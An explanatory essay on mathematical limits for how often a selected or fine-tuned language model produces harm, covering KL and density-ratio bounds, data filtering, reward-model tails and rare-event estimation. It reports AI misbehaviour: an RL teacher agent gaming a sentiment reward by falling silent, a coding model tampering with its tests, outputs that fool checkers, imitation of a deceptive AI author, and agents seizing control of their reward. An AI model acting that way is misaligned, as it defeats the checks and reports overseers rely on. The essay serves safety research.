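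Several models can partly substitute for one trusted distribution. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the k models give that output, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it declines to answer. The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

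Suppose two of three models give a harmful output a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the third gives it 0.5. With s = 2, the algorithm accepts that output about 6 times in a billion when the third model proposes it. But the safe models must often agree with each other, or the algorithm will reject good answers too. If each round has a 50% chance of acceptance, all ten rounds fail only 0.1% of the time. If the chance is 1%, all ten fail 90% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 300 rounds, which raises the limit on harm to 300 times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little.

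### Why a limit on KL divergence protects less

KL divergence averages the log of the density ratio, so a limit on it can leave room for a very large ratio on a small set of outputs. To see how much harm it allows, sort all outputs into harmful and harmless. Merging outputs into groups never increases KL divergence, so with h = q(H),

KL(q‖p) ≥ h log(h/ε) + (1 − h) log((1 − h)/(1 − ε))

The right-hand side equals h log(1/ε), plus h log h + (1 − h) log(1 − h), plus (1 − h) log(1/(1 − ε)). The middle part is lowest at h = 1/2, where it equals −log 2, and the last part is never negative. This gives KL(q‖p) ≥ h log(1/ε) − log 2, or

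q(H) ≤ (KL(q‖p) + log 2) / log(1/ε)

Suppose the base model produces a harmful output with probability ε = 10⁻⁶, and we use best-of-100 sampling. The KL divergence is at most log 100 − 0.99, or about 3.62, and log(1/ε) is about 13.82. The KL bound therefore limits the probability of harm to (3.62 + 0.69)/13.82, or about 0.31. The factor guarantee limits it to 100ε, or 0.0001.

Best-of-100 can't produce the harm 31% of the time, because the factor guarantee also applies to it. But another distribution with the same KL divergence, about 3.62, can come close. It gives harmful outputs a total probability of 0.306 and scales down all the others in proportion. This makes harmful outputs 306,000 times as likely, but the log of that number is only 12.6, and it has a weight of less than a third in the average that defines the divergence. Someone who knows only the KL divergence can't rule out this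 distribution.

Making the harm rarer in the base model only slightly lowers the bound that a KL limit puts on its probability. If ε falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², the factor guarantee falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁰, while the bound from the KL limit only halves, to about 0.16. Guaranteeing a probability of at most 10⁻⁴ at the original ε would require a KL divergence of no more than about 0.00036, which is 10,000 times smaller than for best-of-100. However, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) notes that a harm with a base probability of exactly zero stays impossible at any finite KL divergence.

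Vyas and colleagues recover nearly the factor guarantee from KL divergence by assuming that the log ratio of outputs drawn from q almost always stays near its average. The probability of a harm is then at most its original probability multiplied by a little more than exp(KL), plus δ, the probability that the log ratio is further from its average. With δ = 0.001, the limit can never fall below 0.001. The distribution that produces the harm 30.6% of the time violates the assumption, because its log ratio is 12.6 on harmful outputs and about −0.4 on all others.

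The choice of penalty therefore matters in training too. The forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of penalties with KL divergence at one end and the log of the largest density ratio at the other. The KL penalty leads to a reward tilt and the largest-ratio penalty to a quantilizer. The post warns that with any penalty in the family except the largest-ratio one, some outputs may become much more likely than they were under the base distribution.

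The factor exp(1/β) still applies to an ideal tilt with rewards between 0 and 1, but it may not hold for a trained network, which only approximates the tilt. If the developer has measured only the network's average KL divergence, only the weaker limit follows from that measurement.

### Ten million responses

At a harm rate of 0.0001, ten million responses would include 1,000 harmful ones. The base model would produce about 10, and the KL limit of 0.31 would allow about 3.1 million.

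According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), people query language models billions of times a day, so even rare unsafe behavior will occur. For example, at a billion responses a day, a rate of 0.0001 would give 100,000 harmful responses daily. The same paper finds that instruction-tuned models give harmful answers to many requests when sampled repeatedly, even without a jailbreak prompt.

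To keep the expected rate of harmful responses below one in ten million with best-of-100, the base model's probability of producing one, ε, must be below 10⁻⁹. A developer can meet this target by lowering ε or the number of samples, n. Lowering n gives up some of the benefit of selection, so it would be better to start from a model that is less likely to produce the harm.

### Filtering the pretraining data

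One way to lower ε is to remove the relevant knowledge from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered the data for some of them.

Their filter works in two stages. The first searches each document for key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the target topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled documents decides which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

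The strongest filter skips the classifier and removes every document with enough flagged terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining stage and 9.36% in a final stage with more specialized text. A weaker filter used the classifier only in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that experts designed as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model is given each option separately and is correct if it assigns the right one the highest probability. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version and showed no apparent loss of ability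 outside biology.

These are accuracy scores, so they don't give ε for any harmful output. A small fall in accuracy could mean a large fall in ε if the harm requires many facts. Suppose a harmful answer needs ten independent facts. A model that gets each one right 90% of the time would produce the full answer 35% of the time. At 25% per fact, the chance is about one in a million. Removing documents about one topic would not make insults and other harms that need little special knowledge rarer, because the model could still write them.

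The main advantage of filtering appears when someone can change the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, fail within at most several hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't undo the effect of filtering either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

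That attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs and used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, so the result doesn't show how well the models would resist a larger, better-funded attack. A different attack, which optimized small changes to the models' internal activations, worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions. It failed when the answer options weren't shown, so the researchers suspect that it taught the models to exploit the multiple-choice format.

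Filtering offers little protection if the missing information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding the abstract changes the starting distribution, as pasting a copyrighted work into the prompt does, so a low ε measured without the abstract no longer applies.

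Circuit breaking made up for some of this weakness. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer. But none of the models resisted an attack that combined further training with the abstract. The researchers also added false biology to the training data, hoping to make the knowledge harder to restore. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores.

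O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer that keeps the weights private could use this weakness to give only trusted users a model connected to a database of the removed material. They also argue that when dangerous text is easy to find, a model that can search for it adds little, since a person could run the same search. That argument is weaker for an agent that can find and combine many documents its user wouldn't understand.

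## Where does that protection fail?

The limit q(H) ≤ M·ε is reassuring only if ε, the base model's probability of harm, is as low as the developer thinks. The base model may be less safe than the people whose text it learned from, a new prompt can raise ε, and a very small ε is hard to measure. If the desired behavior is very rare, M can be so large that most selected outputs are fakes.

### A model of safe people can be less safe than they are

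People often trust a base model because it imitates human writing. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* relied on this when it proposed a model prompted to imitate a good person as the trusted distribution. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that imitation can't justify that much trust, because training a model to predict people hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to things they never do, even though it heavily penalizes giving too little probability to things they do.

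Let τ be the output distribution of some trusted people who never produce the harm H. Suppose the base model p gives H a probability of 0.001 and is otherwise proportional to τ. Then KL(τ‖p) is log(1/0.999), or about 0.001, so p is an almost perfect imitation of τ by the usual measure. But KL(p‖τ) is infinite, because τ gives H zero probability and p does not.

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that makes two points close to each other under ordinary distances when both are close to a third. The paper proves that q and τ can both be as close to p as one likes while KL(q‖τ) is infinite. So a developer who keeps a trained model close to the base model hasn't necessarily kept it close to the people.

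The paper's main theorem shows that an ideal predictor has this fault too. The predictor is Bayesian and considers every computable hypothesis about how the people choose their actions. It gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in the shortest program for it, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction, and no real computer can carry it out exactly.

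Take any hypothesis ν about the people, and any event E that has never happened. A second hypothesis, ν′, behaves exactly like ν until E happens and then switches to earning as much reward as possible. The proof has three steps:

1. The program for ν′ is longer than the program for ν by some number of bits Δ, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times as large.
2. Before E happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions. No amount of training data can favor one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
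3. Every ν has such a partner. When E happens, the predictor therefore gives the switch a total probability of at least 2^(−Δ), and an agent can adopt it at a KL cost of at most Δ bits.

If Δ were 20 bits, the predictor would give the switch a probability of at least about one in a million, and adopting it would use at most 13.9 nats of KL divergence. These bounds don't depend on the people's own conduct, so they hold even if the people would never behave that way. Limiting the largest density ratio to M doesn't rule out the switch either when M is at least 2^Δ, because by step 3 the switch makes no output more than 2^Δ times as likely as it was under the predictor.

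Δ is the length of the code needed to compute the reward, recognize E and search for a good plan, plus a term for a number the search needs. More training data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that any E that has still never happened takes longer to describe. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It compares this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

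The theorem is worrying only if near-maximal reward is harmful, for example because the agent can get it only by seizing control of how people reward it. The agent must also be capable enough to find such a plan. Nobody knows Δ for a realistic case, and real language models only roughly resemble Solomonoff induction, so they may give simple switches much more or much less probability than the ideal predictor does.

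### The silent teacher

The same paper tests part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. An agent trained from Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral itself played the student. After each student reply, the agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 according to how positive a small sentiment classifier judged the reply. Conversations ended at 256 tokens.

The researchers first tried the usual fixed KL penalty but couldn't find a setting that worked. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy that made the penalty negligible, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. They instead built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the conversation.

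With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. It used most of the budget at the start, because once both speakers have been silent for a few turns, Mixtral itself predicts more silence. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all its budget trying to force the silence but couldn't do so completely.

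When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations, the untrained teacher beat the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to make a pattern typical if the base model produces it in one of every e¹⁰ (about 22,000) conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent is further from the human data than from the base model, as the argument implies, but they didn't measure how common such conversations are.

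The experiment also shows why a low KL per token offers little reassurance. Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had a lower KL per token, but the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often.

The evidence for the full theorem is limited. The researchers ran three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little. Silence is a simple behavior that happened to earn a high reward. In the theorem, though, the behavior is simple because "maximize the reward" is a short instruction, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test this step.

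### An imitator that asks for help

The paper's remedy is to replace the base model with the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which deliberately underestimates the probability of each action. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person it is imitating, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

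Suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.3. If even one plausible hypothesis gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

As long as the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any limit relative to the imitator therefore also holds relative to the person. If p is the imitator and τ is the person, then q(y) ≤ M·p(y) and p(y) ≤ τ(y) together imply q(y) ≤ M·τ(y), and the same reasoning works for KL divergence. The true description stays in the set with high probability if the inclusion threshold is low enough, but a lower threshold admits more hypotheses, so they disagree more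 and the imitator asks for help more often.

The imitator asks for help less often over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over an infinite lifetime, so the probability must shrink toward zero. They also simulated a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million hypotheses about the agent's taste. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times, on roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit.

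Nobody has built a language model this way, and an exact version would have to track far too many hypotheses. Several trained models could stand in for the hypotheses, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* is reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. It also says that staying close to human behavior could limit how far a system can surpass people.

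### When false successes outnumber true ones

Suppose a base model produces a true solution to a hard problem with probability 10⁻⁶, and a false one that fools the checker with probability 10⁻⁵. As with the coding model that sometimes tampered with its tests, conditioning on acceptance makes both kinds more common by the same factor. The share of accepted outputs that are false is

10⁻⁵ / (10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶) ≈ 91%

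A larger sampling budget doesn't change this share, which only a better checker can raise. If the checker rejected 90% of the false solutions and still accepted every true one, half of the accepted outputs would be true. For 99% to be true, it would have to reject about 99.9% of the false ones. The share falls on harder problems if true solutions become rare faster than convincing false ones do. If true solutions occur at a rate of 10⁻⁹ and convincing false ones still occur at 10⁻⁵, only one accepted output in 10,000 is true.

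*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the general difficulty as a gap between observations and facts. A developer can condition a model on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there, because the picture would look the same if a thief had taken the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera. Similarly, a developer can condition on "the checker accepts this proof", but not on "this proof is correct".

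The paper's larger concern is that conditioning on an outstanding result can change which kind of author the model imitates. An exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was most likely played by excellent humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. For example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a relevant text having been written by an AI. It also assigns a 1% chance to an AI author producing a result this good, and a 1 in 100 million chance to a human author doing so. After conditioning on the result, the model assigns a probability of about 99% to an AI author.

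An AI author could be harmless, but if the model predicts that some advanced AI systems would publish deceptive work, it may imitate one of them. The paper's example is a request for a complete solution to AI alignment, which people are very unlikely to produce soon. The most probable author of such a text might be a deceptive AI trying to manipulate its readers. The imitation can be dangerous even if the model isn't brilliant, just as advice from a person doing their best to act like a malicious superintelligence would be untrustworthy.

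There is little direct evidence that models reason like this. The paper offers a single sample, in which GPT-3.5, asked who wrote an article on AI that it had just generated, answered "an AI writer". The developers had tuned the model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI. The 91% calculation doesn't depend on any of this and holds for any model whose fakes outnumber its successes.

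### Heavy-tailed reward errors

When scores are a matter of degree, as they often are, the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is the output's true value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as a normally distributed error is.

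Suppose the chance that an output's true value exceeds t is 2⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed, while the chance that its error exceeds t is 1/t², which is heavy-tailed. An error above t is then about ten times as likely as a true value above t when t = 10, and about 2,600 times as likely when t = 20, so stricter selection increasingly favors outputs with large errors over outputs with high true value.

Kwa and colleagues prove that conditioning on a high score can fail to improve the true value. If the error in the score is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value returns to its base-model level as the required score rises. If the error is independent but very light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead rises without bound.

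A limit on KL divergence doesn't give protection when the base model's scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the base model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t² for every t above 1, so its average score is 2. Outputs that score above a million have a total probability of 10⁻¹² and an average score of two million. Raising their probability to 10⁻⁵ adds 20 to the average score, for a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. The other 99.999% of outputs keep their relative probabilities, so if the extreme scores are errors, users get almost exactly what the base model would have given them. The proof repeats this with ever higher cutoffs to show that the average score can be as high as one likes at a KL divergence as low as one likes.

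Such a distribution makes the extreme outputs ten million times as likely, so a limit on the largest density ratio would rule it out at any moderate M. But a reward tilt with unbounded rewards has no such limit. A model with a maximum output length has finitely many outputs, so its rewards always have a maximum, but Kwa and colleagues count a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it follows a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

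They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's scores were close to a normal distribution. A search for text with extreme scores also found little to exploit. A model that produced the search's best text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama, but its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher than Llama's.

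These results are reassuring about the two models tested, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Light tails are also not enough if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the scorer is right on average at every level of quality but makes errors only on middling answers. Selecting for very high scores then returns mostly middling answers that were scored too high. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why real reward models give misleading scores under heavy optimization even though their scores look light-tailed. Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails but can introduce new errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

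### A limit for one prompt says nothing about another

Since ε depends on the prompt, even rewording a request can change the limit on harm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measured the size of this effect. The researchers had another language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways without changing its meaning, then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to every version. None of the versions was a deliberate jailbreak. The table gives the estimates for one request, which asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes.

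| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

For Llama and the original wording, the factor-M guarantee limits best-of-100 to a harm rate of about 0.000013. The rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer by a factor of about two million, to 0.28. Since 100 × 0.28 is more than 1, the guarantee sets no limit on the harm rate for the reworded request. The table shows the worst of 25 attempts, so a typical rewording raises the probability less, but someone who wants a harmful answer can also make 25 attempts.

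More generally, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within a simplified theoretical framework, that if a model shows a behavior with positive probability, some prompts can trigger it, and that the probability of triggering it increases with the prompt's length.

A developer can average over prompts instead. If ε is the average harm rate over the requests users send, best-of-100 raises that average by a factor of at most 100. This bound holds only while users keep sending the same mix of requests. An attacker who finds one bad wording and repeats it changes the mix, and so does a company that gives the model new standing instructions.

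### Measuring a harm too rare to see

In the earlier example, keeping the rate of harmful responses from best-of-100 below one in ten million required an ε below 10⁻⁹. By the rule of three, showing that ε is this low with 95% confidence takes three billion outputs without a single harmful one. Smaller tests provide very little information about probabilities in this range. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that ordinary sampling can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰, because the estimate is almost always zero in both cases.

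Tests that take one answer per request can miss harms that are far more common. *Estimating Tail Risks* gave five instruction-tuned models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. For each request, it first took one answer by always choosing the most probable token, then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A smaller language model judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
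|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column may be too high. A judge that wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 such answers. The researchers acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

They used importance sampling to estimate these probabilities with less compute. They drew answers from a version of each model that they had steered toward harm, then used density ratios to correct for the change. They kept this version close to the original by blending the two versions' next-token probabilities, and could let the original model take over after the first few tokens.

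The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. But the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence of accuracy far below 10⁻⁴. The estimates near 10⁻⁷ in the table of rewordings were not checked against ordinary sampling. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original model does produce, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample. This could plausibly happen, since prompted and steered samplers covered the true posterior poorly in PosteriorBench. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

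*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It splits a rare event into rising score levels and multiplies the chances of reaching each level from the one before, much as the ten-step example split a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ into ten steps of 0.1. The event it measures is a chosen token being the model's top prediction, which is much simpler to estimate than how often a whole answer is harmful. It also proposes a new way to grade such estimates, because underestimating can hide a real failure, while overestimating wastes effort on a false alarm.

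### Forecasting from the worst requests

A developer also needs to know about untested requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test request draws out a given behavior, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities. They found that −log Q(n) often falls as a power of n, where Q(n) is the probability for the worst request in n.

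Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million, of producing a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of e⁻⁸, or about one in 3,000. If each tenfold increase in requests keeps halving the exponent, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of e⁻⁴, about 2%, and the worst of 100,000 will have e⁻², about 14%. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would probably have produced no bad answers.

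Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base models. They fitted the line to the ten highest values in each test set of 100 to 1,000 requests, then used it to forecast the highest value among up to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests, were too low 72% of the time.

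Most of these tests measured harm as the probability of one specific sentence, which is quick to compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled full answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases when the worst request would succeed more than half the time. *Estimating Tail Risks* fills part of this gap by feeding its own estimates for whole answers into a similar forecast. Using 30% of its reworded requests, it predicted the worst cases among the other 70% fairly well.

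Forecasts of this kind assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ, and they note that attackers adapt to the model. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 tests to a billion daily requests would extrapolate a thousand times further, from the same ten points.

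### Bounds that are certain in one direction

None of these estimates comes with a guarantee. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, provide one, but only for a lower bound on the probability of harm. They treat all possible answers to a fixed prompt as a tree that branches at every token, and search the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. When a partial answer is already harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so they add the partial answer's probability to a running total. The search finds only some of the harmful branches, so the true probability is at least as large as the total. A poor search makes the bound less useful, but the bound still holds as long as the checker is right about what counts as harmful.

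They asked Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank and allowed each method only 1,000 generated tokens. At temperature 0.4, ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, which gave a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of 0.10, with 95% confidence, on the probability of one. The tree search raised the lower bound to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The upper bound of 0.10 is still about 75,000 times higher, and the true probability could be anywhere between the two.

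The factor-M guarantee needs an upper bound on the probability of harm. A lower bound can prove that a model is too dangerous for some purpose, but it can't prove that the model is safe, however long the search runs without finding harm. Nazeri and colleagues get their upper bounds from ordinary sampling, so a bound of 10⁻⁹ still requires billions of harmless outputs for each prompt.
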